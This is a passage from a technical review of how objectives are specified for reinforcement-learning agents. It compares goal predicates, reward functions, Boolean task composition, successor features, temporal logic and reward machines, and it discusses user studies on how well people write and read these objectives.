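| Variables that count | Full-state goals | Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
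| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The model does well on most of these goals, but it often fails when a goal specifies both the cube's position and its rotation. If the two conditions were independent, separate success rates of 100% and 57% would imply 57% for the pair, about twice the actual 29%. The comparison is rough because the position goals came from the benchmark and the others from held-out recordings. Still, the policy trained on full-state goals did better on this pair, perhaps because it always had to match both conditions in training. A person can add a condition to a query immediately, but the policy may not have learned to satisfy the combination.

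Training on many kinds of goal can also make a policy worse at the one people want. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a position in a maze, success fell from 82% to 54% with one learning algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another. With the variables fixed in advance, the same algorithms scored 91% and 65%, so ignoring the legs did not cause the drop. The more likely cause is interference between the many queries, which Vélez García and colleagues mention as a risk of the method.

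All five algorithms did better on AntMaze when the queries marked meaningful groups of variables chosen using human knowledge, such as the robot's pose, instead of random ones, but the average on the manipulation tasks stayed at 55%.

All of these experiments gave the policy exact state variables, not images. A robot with a camera would first need a detector or a learned representation to supply those variables.

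### Combining goals with AND, OR and NOT

Predicates combine using ordinary logic. If g₁ and g₂ are goal predicates that each take the value 0 or 1, then "g₁ AND g₂" is the smaller of the two values, "g₁ OR g₂" is the larger, and "NOT g₁" is 1 − g₁. The corresponding goal sets are the intersection, the union and the complement.

The agent still needs a policy for the combined goal, and mixing its existing policies may not produce one. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat in a room with one big cheese and two small ones, blue on one side and pink on the other. One goal is to reach the big cheese and the blue one, and another is to reach the big cheese and the pink one, so the best path for each goal curves toward a different side. Averaging the two paths could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it collects all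 three.

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) shows how an agent can act on a combined goal without further training. The method applies to tasks that end when the agent reaches one of a fixed set of final states. Suppose the robot can put the cup down in four places. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the final reward is 2 if the place meets the goal and −0.1 if it does not. One goal is "the cup is on a shelf" and another is "the cup is by the window". Only the shelf by the window meets both.

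An ordinary value function gives the return from the best available final state. That state is the shelf by the door for the first goal and the table by the window for the second, because both are close. Neither value function contains information about reaching the shelf by the window, so no combination of the two can guide the robot there. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function, which gives a separate value for each final state. To combine two goals, the agent takes the smaller of the two values for each final state for AND, or the larger for OR. It then heads for the final state with the highest result.

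| Final place | Steps away | On a shelf | By the window | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf by the door | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | **1.7** |
| Shelf by the window | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Table by the window | 4 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 | **1.6** |
| Sink | 5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

For AND, the robot goes to the shelf by the window, although it is the furthest away. For OR, all three places in bold or with a value of 0.5 are acceptable, and the robot goes to the nearest. Averaging the two rewards, a shortcut in earlier work, would give the wrong answer for AND. The shelf by the door would score (2 − 0.1)/2 − 0.3 = 0.65, more than the 0.5 for the shelf by the window, so the robot would go there and meet only one of the two conditions.

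To apply NOT, the agent needs two more value functions, one for a task in which every final state is desirable and one for a task in which none is. It adds these two and subtracts the original goal's value function. For "NOT on a shelf", this gives −0.4 for the shelf by the door, −1.6 for the shelf by the window, 1.6 for the table and 1.5 for the sink, so the robot goes to the table.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in a small four-room world. After training on two goals, "one of the top rooms" and "one of the left rooms", the agent could solve all 16 tasks that AND, OR and NOT can produce from them. In a simple video game, an agent working from images learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or anything with exactly one of the two properties.

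The proof that the combined policies are optimal assumes that every action has a deterministic outcome and that the tasks differ only in their rewards for final states. AND requires a single final state to meet both conditions. In the rat example, that state would have to record which cheeses the rat had already collected.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) presents a simpler version of the method. When outcomes are certain, the best route to a given final state is the same for every task, and the task affects only the reward on arrival. The agent therefore needs only the two value functions it already uses for NOT. For any combination of goals, it works out which final states meet the condition, takes their values from the first function, and takes the values of the other final states from the second. Boolean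 combination then amounts to choosing among goals the agent already knows how to reach, much as the Attribute Planner chooses among matching attribute sets.

Combining policies for separate goals stops working when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can place a cup on the left or right half of a shelf, succeeding 80% of the time and otherwise dropping it. It can also slide the cup onto the shelf, which never fails but leaves the cup on a random half. For either "left half" or "right half" alone, placing the cup is better, with an 80% chance of success against 50%. For the goal "left half OR right half", sliding always succeeds, but a robot that combines its policies for the two separate goals would never slide the cup.

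Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every set of desired final states has a different best action. With 16 final states there are 65,535 such sets, too many to train for separately. In their tests, combined policies stayed close to optimal when the agent rarely slipped and fell further behind as slips became more common. The Attribute Planner has a similar weakness because its policy always aims at one attribute set, even when several would satisfy the goal.

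### Changing rewards without retraining

Much of the flexibility described so far comes from taking the goal as an input and planning explicitly, neither of which requires predicates. In the block-stacking experiment, the reinforcement-learning policies received the same attribute goals as the Attribute Planner but did far worse without a planner. The Boolean method of Nangue Tasse and colleagues can also combine rewards directly, defining AND as the smaller of two rewards and OR as the larger. Their proof covers final rewards with more than two possible values.

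Successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, let people change a reward's weights without retraining. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φ is a measurable feature of what just happened, such as whether a glass broke, and each w is its weight. For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of every feature. These totals are the successor features, ψ. The policy's value under any set of weights is then

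Q = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + w_dψ_d

Suppose one feature is 1 when the cup arrives on the shelf and another is 1 when a glass breaks. A policy that reaches directly across the counter has successor features of 0.9 and 0.5, while a policy that detours around the glasses has 0.7 and 0.1. If arrival has a weight of 1 and a broken glass has a weight of −0.2, the direct policy has a value of 0.8 and the detour 0.68. If the owner changes the weight of a broken glass to −1, the values become 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot can switch to the detour immediately.

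The agent can also combine stored policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. If the value estimates are exact, the result is at least as good as every stored policy. Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest known weights + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector and ε is the error in the value estimates. The limit is loose. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and no estimation error, a distance of only 0.1 allows a loss of 2, which is more than the entire return in a task with a single reward of 1.

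The method did much better in practice than this limit guarantees. In a navigation game where the values of three types of object changed 250 times, it earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. A simulated robot arm that trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others.

Newer systems accept many more kinds of reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) surveys these "zero-shot" systems, which can pursue a new reward without further training or planning. It treats goal-conditioned learning as the special case in which every task is to reach a goal state. One method it describes takes the reward as a set of example states, each with a number attached. If the numbers are all 0 or 1, the examples are the same as labels for a predicate.

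*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies this approach to a real humanoid robot, using a single policy that accepts a goal, a reward or a motion to copy. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the main technique behind these systems relies on effective exploration during training, so a new reward can fail for the same reason as the goal "the cup is in the dishwasher".

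### The remaining advantage of predicates

People can change both predicates and rewards without retraining, so the remaining difference is how the edits work. If successor features used human-defined attributes as their features, people could set objectives by weighting named conditions. But a weighted sum of separate attributes cannot express AND. Suppose the reward should be 1 when the cup is on the shelf and the door is closed, and 0 otherwise. The reward must be 0 when only the cup condition is true, so that condition's weight has to be 0. The same applies to the door condition. The weighted sum is then also 0 when both conditions are true.

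Designers can fix this by adding a feature for "the cup is on the shelf and the door is closed", but only before the agent learns its successor features. To cover every goal that people might build from ten attributes, they would need a feature for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attribute sets. The more general zero-shot systems can accept a reward that is 1 only when both conditions hold, but writing that reward amounts to writing a predicate.

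Edits to a predicate also have more limited effects than edits to a weighted reward. Adding "AND no glass is broken" to a goal rules out some final states and leaves the existing conditions in force. A reward penalty for broken glasses, however, can change how the robot treats everything else. If the penalty is large enough, the robot may leave the cup where it is, because any attempt to move it could break a glass. To prevent this, the owner has to compare the new weight with all the others.

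Weighted rewards are more useful than predicates when the conditions conflict. If the robot cannot reach the shelf without breaking a glass, the weights determine whether moving the cup is worth breaking the glass. A predicate treats every outcome that fails the combined goal as equally bad, so the owner has to decide which condition to drop.

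## Whether people can read and write goals better than rewards

Being able to edit a predicate is useful only if people write the condition they mean and can tell what the agent will do with it. Rani and colleagues note that published work often treats it as obvious that goals are better than rewards for this purpose. They tested this in a user study, mostly with people who had never taken an AI course.

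### The user study

The study used three simulated tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that has to charge its battery and deliver a passenger. Each task had six or seven true-or-false conditions, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. None of the tasks involved randomness.

Fifteen people watched a video for each task and wrote both a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour in it. To write a goal, they picked facts from a list. To write a reward function, they filled in a table of roughly 24 to 35 scores, one for every combination of fact and action. For example, they might give 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Another fifteen people read a correct goal or reward function and chose which of three videos matched it.

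A goal counted as correct if it contained all the required facts and none that were false at the end of the video. To judge a reward function, Rani and colleagues computed the optimal behaviour under it and compared that behaviour with the video.

| Part of the study | People | Answers per method | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
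| Writing, with clearer videos | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with scores for facts only | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 45 | 93% | 91% |

In the main study, people wrote only 8 correct goals out of 45, compared with 21 correct reward functions. Their most common mistake when writing goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the video. For example, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, so the robot could not achieve the whole list. They included steps in a predicate that describes only the result. A reward function can accommodate steps more easily, since the robot can earn a few points for picking up the suitcase and still deliver it.

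The paper describes these errors inconsistently. In the main results table, Rani and colleagues label all 37 incorrect goals as giving only some of the facts. In the text, they say that 75% of the incorrect goals included wrong facts and "0.027%" left some out. The text is probably right about the kind of error, and "0.027%" is probably meant as a proportion, since one goal out of 37 is about 0.027.

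In the first follow-up, the videos highlighted facts as they became false. The share of correct goals rose to 73%, but the share of correct rewards also rose, to 67%. With only five people, it is hard to tell how much of this came from the videos and how much from who took part. The second follow-up used only the suitcase task and had people score facts without actions. Rani and colleagues conclude that actions had helped people write rewards. The percentages do not obviously support this, because people wrote correct rewards more often without actions (67%) than with them (47%). However, the 47% comes from the main study, which also covered two other tasks.

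The large gap in the main study therefore seems to come mostly from one misunderstanding about what a goal is, which clearer videos may largely prevent. In the follow-ups, scores for goals and rewards never differed by more than one correct answer.

Mistakes in goals may also be easier to catch. If a goal combines facts that are never true together, a planner like the Attribute Planner finds no route to it and can report this before the robot moves. With a mistaken reward function, training still pushes the agent toward the behaviour that earns the most reward.

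People found goals easier to write than rewards, even when they got the goals wrong. On average, they took 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward function (the paper gives no unit, but only seconds seem plausible). On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the mental demand at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. Thirteen of the fifteen participants found goals easier to specify, and eleven found them more intuitive. They also rated their own performance higher with goals (14.2 against 10.2), although they had written fewer than half as many correct ones. This is worrying because people who feel confident have less reason to check their work.

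The differences in time and mental demand were statistically significant, but the tests treated 45 answers from 15 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

In the prediction test, 42 of 45 answers were correct for goals and 41 of 45 for rewards. Both scores are so close to perfect that the test could hardly have shown an advantage for either method. Real tasks may have dozens of facts and uncertain outcomes. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

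### Saying too little or too much

An objective can allow the intended behaviour and still be flawed. Rani and colleagues call an objective underspecified if some other behaviour is also optimal under it. They call it overspecified if only the intended behaviour is optimal but a smaller objective would have had the same result. A goal's size is its number of facts, and a reward function's size is its number of non-zero scores.

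Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot wants the cup at the left end of the shelf, and both ends are equally easy to reach. The goal "the cup is on the shelf" is underspecified, because the robot may choose the right end. The goal "the cup is at the left end of the shelf and the table is empty" is overspecified if the table was empty anyway. The extra condition makes no difference today, but if someone leaves a newspaper on the table tomorrow, the robot has to clear it away before it can finish.

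People more often specified too much than too little, the opposite of what Rani and colleagues expected. Six of the eight correct goals in the main study were overspecified, as were 16 of the 21 correct reward functions and every correct answer in the follow-ups.

The scoring slightly favored reward functions, because four underspecified ones counted as correct, while a goal with a missing fact counted as incorrect. This does not explain the gap in the main study, because even without those four, 38% of the reward functions were correct, about twice the percentage for goals.

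People may have left out so little because all the facts were on the screen in front of them. They omit more when they write in their own words. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked what instructions they would give another person. For one-step tasks, the instructions contained 95% of the necessary actions, objects and destinations. For tasks with three or more steps, they contained 74%, and the share of steps that people stated separately fell from 100% to 21%.

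Some of these omissions would not matter for a predicate, because predicates do not need to mention actions. When Xu and Wu gave instructions to a robot policy, describing the desired outcome instead of the actions lowered its success rate by only 4.5 percentage points. Giving only the purpose, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour, lowered it by 15.2 points. A fixed vocabulary may therefore help by showing people what they can specify, at least while the list is short enough to read.

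An agent could also try to work out what people left unsaid. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from the person's checking account, which also satisfies the goal "the rent is paid" but triggers overdraft fees.

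Sikes and Sreedharan removed facts from the goals of standard planning problems and asked language models to recover them. The models could see the plan that the simulated user expected, which contained clues, but the best model found exactly the missing facts in only 15% to 56% of problems, depending on the type. None of the models asked a question unless told to, although asking helped a lot in some types of problem. These were fairly small open-weight models, so stronger ones may do better. The missing facts were chosen at random, so the experiment does not measure how often people leave things out.

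### Experts and reward functions

Experts also make many mistakes with rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, becomes thirsty at random, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The experts had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so that the agent would spend as little time hungry as possible.

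A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available learning algorithms. But 97% of the experts added other rewards to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward function that encouraged the wrong behaviour for some positions of the food and water.

The main cause was that 83% of the experts judged how good each state was by itself and ignored how rewards add up over time. One expert assigned a reward of 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, between the values for the worst and best states. With this reward function, the agent's best strategy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

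This is good evidence that weights are easy to get wrong, since only two true-or-false conditions were involved. It is weaker evidence for goals, because nobody in the study wrote one. The correct reward function was the predicate "the agent is not hungry" turned into a number, but the agent had to satisfy it as often as possible rather than reach a goal once. The experts' reward functions also had to work for every position of the food and water, while the people in the study by Rani and colleagues only had to reproduce one video, so the experts' 47% success rate can't be compared with the non-experts' 47%.

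Reading rewards is also hard in the food-and-water task. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose which of two reward functions would train a better agent. They chose correctly 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result. The 65% accuracy is far below the 91% in the prediction test by Rani and colleagues, probably because rewards in the food-and-water task keep accumulating, while the suitcase task ends when the suitcase is delivered.

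The practitioners' accuracy rose to 93% when they also saw a score for each reward function. The score measured how closely the function's ranking of 12 sample behaviours matched a ranking presented as the expert's. Better tools can therefore offset much of the difficulty of reading rewards, but someone has to rank the samples first.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes a more direct comparison of how well people predict, diagnose and correct an agent's behaviour when given its objectives as code or in plain language. So far it offers only expected outcomes.

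### Checking what a goal allows

To approve a goal, a person has to recognise the behaviour it was meant to produce and also notice any bad behaviour it allows. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, using signal temporal logic, a formal language that can express both what conditions must be true and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met a specification would win a simple game of capture the flag.

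Participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They usually recognised specifications that guaranteed a win, but tended to approve ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had thought of one winning plan. Participants preferred specifications translated into English, but were no more accurate with them. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better overall, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

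People would probably do better with conditions on a single state, which have no time limits to keep track of. But they could easily make the same mistake. An owner who reads "the cup is on the shelf" may picture a tidy kitchen and approve the goal, without realizing that it also allows a broken plate on the floor. The prediction test by Rani and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because only one of the three videos was ever correct.

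Writing goals may be even harder than reading them. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which people trained in logic translated formulas into English well but made many errors when translating English into formulas.

### The goal, the plan and the networks

A person who wants to know what the Attribute Planner will do can read its goal and its plan, but not the neural networks that detect attributes and choose actions.

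The written goal is a list of named conditions, and a block-stacking plan usually has only a few steps, so a person can read the plan before the agent starts and object to a step. This advantage comes from the planner, because a goal-conditioned policy without one has a readable goal but no plan to inspect.

The plan is less informative than it looks because it contains only what the vocabulary covers. For example, "the cup is in the sink, then on the table, then on the shelf" does not show whether the robot's arm will pass over the glasses. The planner may also choose a new route after any action, so the agent can depart from the plan someone approved. Because of aliasing, a plan can also look reasonable but be physically impossible.

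Checking the planner's alternatives is much harder than checking one path. After a million practice moves, the transition table that Zhang and colleagues built for block stacking had 144,083 edges. A person reading one edge per second would need 40 hours to read them all. Plans also become harder to read when software invents some of the predicates, as UniPred does.

The networks consist of unnamed learned weights. People can examine them indirectly, for instance with software that explains individual decisions, but those explanations also need testing. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a test in which researchers train a separate agent for each of several goals, show people an explanation of one agent's decision, and ask which goal that agent was pursuing. Predicates don't make the networks easier to understand than hand-written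 rewards do, since agents trained either way use the same kinds of network.

### When an attribute's name is misleading

People can read a goal because its attributes have names, but the agent does not use the names. It works toward states for which the detector outputs "true". Let g(s) be 1 when the goal predicate is true of state s, and let ĝ(s) be 1 when the detector outputs "true" for the predicate in s; both are 0 otherwise. People think they have specified {s : g(s) = 1}, but the agent pursues {s : ĝ(s) = 1}, which can include states people would reject and leave out states they would accept.

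Part of the difference can come from the people who label the examples. One person might count a cup on a tray on the shelf as "on the shelf", while another might not. The detector can also learn the wrong pattern from labels that everyone agrees on. If the cupboard door is closed in every picture of a cup on the shelf, and open in every other picture, the detector might learn to match every label by recognising a closed door.

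Research on image classifiers suggests this concern is realistic. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts chosen by people, such as whether a medical image shows bone spurs. The networks then use only these predictions to produce their final output, such as an estimate of how severe a patient's arthritis is. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) traced the predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. A concept's name is therefore weak evidence of what the network responds to.

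A written goal can also fail in unfamiliar states. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a robot encounters lava, which was not in its terrain classifier's training data. The classifier assigns the lava to an arbitrary category, and the robot may drive into it. The robot's objective is a reward function based on terrain categories, so replacing a predicate with a reward does not remove the problem if both rely on the same detector.

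Designers could reduce the risk by showing people each attribute's name alongside a sample of the states its detector accepts. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend presenting specifications with examples of the behaviour they produce. Examples are easier to check for a predicate than for a reward function, because people only have to decide whether each one belongs, without ranking or scoring it. But the examples have to come from states that someone has already recorded or simulated, so the robot's owner in the lava example could approve every picture and still not know what the classifier would do with lava.

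## What a predicate over states cannot express

Even if a detector never made a mistake, a goal predicate would still describe only the state the robot ends up in. Many ordinary requests ask for more:

- Order: "clean the kitchen before the bathroom". Both rooms are clean at the end, whichever came first.
- Avoidance: "stay out of the study". The robot's final position does not reveal where it has been.
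- Maintenance: "keep the soup warm until the guests arrive". A robot that lets the soup go cold and then reheats it meets the same final condition.
- Partial success: "wash the six glasses". Washing five fails the goal just as washing none does.
- Risk: "95% reliability is enough, and after that be quick". A robot that maximizes its chance of success always prefers 96% to 95%.

Order, avoidance and maintenance depend on history, so designers can express them by adding a record of past events to the state, such as the attribute "the robot has entered the study since the task began". The detector then needs memory, because a single camera image cannot show whether the robot entered the study earlier. Such a record does not help with partial success or risk, which are matters of degree.

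### Two routes to the cup

Rani and colleagues offer a proof that some behaviour is optimal under a reward function but not under any final-state goal. Suppose a robot's owner is in the living room and wants the cup from the kitchen. The robot can go through the study, which takes five steps (two moves, picking up the cup, and two moves back), or through the hall, which takes seven. The owner wants it to use the hall.

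Both trips end in the same state, with the robot and the cup in the living room, so any goal that is true after the hall trip is also true after the study trip. In classical planning, the best plan is the shortest one that reaches the goal, so no goal the owner writes can make the longer hall trip optimal.

To complete the proof, Rani and colleagues need a reward function that makes the hall trip optimal, and they choose one that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has the same return, so the hall trip is optimal, but so are the study trip and smashing the cup. By their own definition, this reward is as underspecified as an objective can be. The test is also stricter for goals than for rewards, because planning favours short plans. Without that preference, every trip that delivers the cup would be optimal for the goal, including the one through the hall.

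The conclusion still holds with a better reward, one that gives 0 for each action of the hall trip in the state where the robot takes it and −1 for every other choice. Only the hall trip then has a return of 0. This reward needs a separate number for each pair of state and action, whereas Rani and colleagues add up scores for the facts that are true in a state, so the example does not prove the proposition for every task in their format.

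A simpler reward is enough for the cup task. The robot receives 1 when the cup arrives and a penalty each time it enters the study. With γ = 0.9, the hall trip is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and the study trip is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66 minus the penalties for entering twice. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the study trip's value to 0.48, so the robot uses the hall, but a penalty of 0.05 lowers it only to 0.57, so the robot still goes through the study. Rewards can therefore express avoidance, but only if someone sets the penalty high enough.

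### Tasks that no reward can express

Reward functions cannot express some goals either. For example, suppose the robot passes through two narrow corridors and can keep left or right in each. The owner doesn't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same in both, so that people know what to expect.

Let a and b be the rewards for keeping left and keeping right in the first corridor, and let c and d be the discounted rewards for keeping left and keeping right in the second.

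| First corridor | Second corridor | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | a + c |
| Right | Right | Yes | b + d |
| Left | Right | No | a + d |
| Right | Left | No | b + c |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of the four numbers makes both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

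Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved this kind of limit using the mirror image of the task, in which the agent must use each action in exactly one of two states. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and such cases became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. (Abel and Ho later restated the theorem as if it held in every finite environment. That is too strong, because with only one state a designer can simply reward the acceptable actions.)

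In practice, the owner loses little. A reward can make the robot keep left in both corridors, which is acceptable but rules out the equally good option of keeping right. If the state records which side the robot used last, a penalty for switching sides solves the problem completely. Without such a record, a final-state goal does worse than a reward because all four policies end in the same place.

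Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, and its answer may not hold in a different environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, began as a language for checking whether systems behave as intended. Its formulas combine predicates using AND, OR, NOT and operators for time:

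- F p: p is true at some point.
- G p: p is true at every step.
- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step until then.

Let "cup" stand for "the cup is in the living room" and "study" for "the robot is in the study". The task "fetch the cup, never enter the study" is then

F cup AND G (NOT study)

A slightly different formula, (NOT study) U cup, allows the robot into the study once it has delivered the cup. Someone who gives the instruction in English could mean either formula. U can also specify an order of events. For example, (NOT bathroom clean) U (kitchen clean) requires the robot to finish the kitchen before the bathroom.

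The order of the operators matters too. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses the task of swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there as F G up. Reversing the operators gives G F up, which only requires the pendulum to be upright infinitely often, so a pendulum that spins forever would satisfy it.

A formula is true or false of a whole history, and the agent tries to maximize the probability that the formula is true. Standard LTL assumes that histories never end. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses LTLf, a version for tasks with finite histories.

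### Reward machines

A reward machine adds a small memory to a reward function. It has a few memory states, rules for moving between them when predicates become true, and a reward for each move. For the cup, it could look like this:

| Current memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | The robot enters the study | Failed | 0 |
| Fetching | The cup arrives in the living room | Done | 1 |
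| Fetching | Anything else | Fetching | 0 |
| Done or Failed | Anything | No change | 0 |

The policy takes the current memory state as input along with the environment state. The hall trip is again worth 0.53, and any delivery through the study is worth 0, with no penalty to tune. This machine corresponds to the formula with U, because where the robot goes no longer matters once the memory is "Done".

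If someone blocks the hall, the robot can no longer succeed, so every policy is worth 0 and the robot has no reason to stay out of the study. The LTL formulas have the same flaw. They also give the robot no reason to leave the study if it enters by accident, since it has already failed. An owner who cares more about the study than the cup can fix the machine by changing the reward in the first row to −1, so that the robot stays out of the study even when it cannot fetch the cup. An LTL formula cannot include such a number.

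### Comparing the languages

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives by which rankings of policies each can express. Final-state predicates are not among the 17, but "reach the goal at some point" is the LTL formula F goal, so they inherit LTL's limits. For household requests, the differences come out as follows, if the state has no added record of history:

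| Request | Final-state predicate | Reward for latest step | LTL | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen before the bathroom | No | As a price | Yes | Yes |
| Stay out of the study | No | As a price | Yes | Yes |
| Keep to the same side in both corridors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five clean glasses are better than three, and three better than none | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 95% reliability is enough | No | No | No | No |

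The last row follows from a proof that no method of scoring individual histories and averaging the scores can express indifference between success probabilities above a threshold. If success scores higher than failure, a higher probability of success always gives a higher average score. Expressing the threshold requires applying a function to the average.

LTL cannot rank the glasses because a formula gives each history only one of two values, so it can never put three policies in strict order when outcomes are certain. Rewards cannot fully express "never". A robot that enters the study with a probability of one in a million at each step is certain to enter eventually if it runs forever, so its chance of satisfying G (NOT study) is 0, while a robot that never enters has a chance of 1. Yet with a penalty of 1 per entry and γ = 0.99, the first robot's expected discounted penalty is only about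 0.0001. Subramani and colleagues prove that a small change in a policy can never cause a sudden jump in its discounted return. Many owners would probably regard the two robots as almost equally good, which matches the reward.

These results conflict with a table in which Abel and Ho rate the logical goals of classical planning as equal to ordinary rewards in expressive power, and temporal logic as greater. Neither logical goals nor temporal logic can express the ranking of the glasses, which a reward can. However, Abel and Ho cite a paper on reward machines for temporal logic, and their rating is right for reward machines, since these can express everything an ordinary reward can.

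Some temporal logics add a score for how strongly a history satisfies a formula. In Zhao and Campos (2021), *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, the score for AND is the lowest of the scores for its parts, so the robot gets credit only for improving the worst part. Washing five of six equally dirty glasses would not raise the score.

### The cost in readability

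Temporal formulas lack some of the simplicity that made predicates attractive. People can read "The cup is on the shelf" without training, but participants in the study by Siu and colleagues often misjudged what a temporal specification guaranteed.

The formulas that researchers use to test agents can be hard going. One from Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, is

(NOT green) U ((blue OR magenta) AND ((NOT green) U yellow))

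In one of the shorter examples, the robot must reach a blue or magenta region and then a yellow one, without touching green before it finishes.

Even specialists can describe a formula imprecisely. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives a formula for visiting A, B and C in sequence while avoiding D, and says that the agent must "loop around" these states. But a single pass satisfies the formula. The agent may also visit B before A, as long as it visits B again after A.

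Zhao and Campos, who worked at Microsoft, considered temporal logic inaccessible to the general public, so they designed a simpler language with five commands: reach, drive (reach a range and stay there as much as possible), avoid, minimize and maximize. Software translates these commands into formulas. The cup task needs only "reach" and "avoid", so a user could state it without learning any logic. The language could not yet express an order of events, because "then" and "until" were planned for a later version.

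### The cost in learning

Yang and colleagues proved that, for most LTL goals, no algorithm can guarantee efficient learning in every environment. Such a guarantee requires the agent to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best one, using an amount of practice that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the LTL formula is true.

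The difficulty arises even with a locked cupboard that has two buttons. Each press of the first button opens the cupboard with probability p, each press of the second jams it permanently with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The goal is "the cupboard is eventually open". An agent that keeps pressing the first button is certain to achieve this goal, while one that only presses the second never will.

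Until the robot has seen the cupboard open or jam, it can only guess which button is which. To have at most a probability δ of ending up with a bad policy, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

practice presses. With δ = 0.05, this is 230 presses if p = 0.01, and about 23,000 if p = 0.0001. The robot does not know p, which could be smaller still, so no number of presses is enough for every cupboard.

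Discounted rewards avoid the problem by giving little weight to the distant future. If the robot earns 1 when the cupboard opens, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, pressing the right button is worth about 0.01, so either button is within ε = 0.1 of optimal. With the LTL goal, choosing the wrong button lowers the chance of success from 1 to 0, however small p is.

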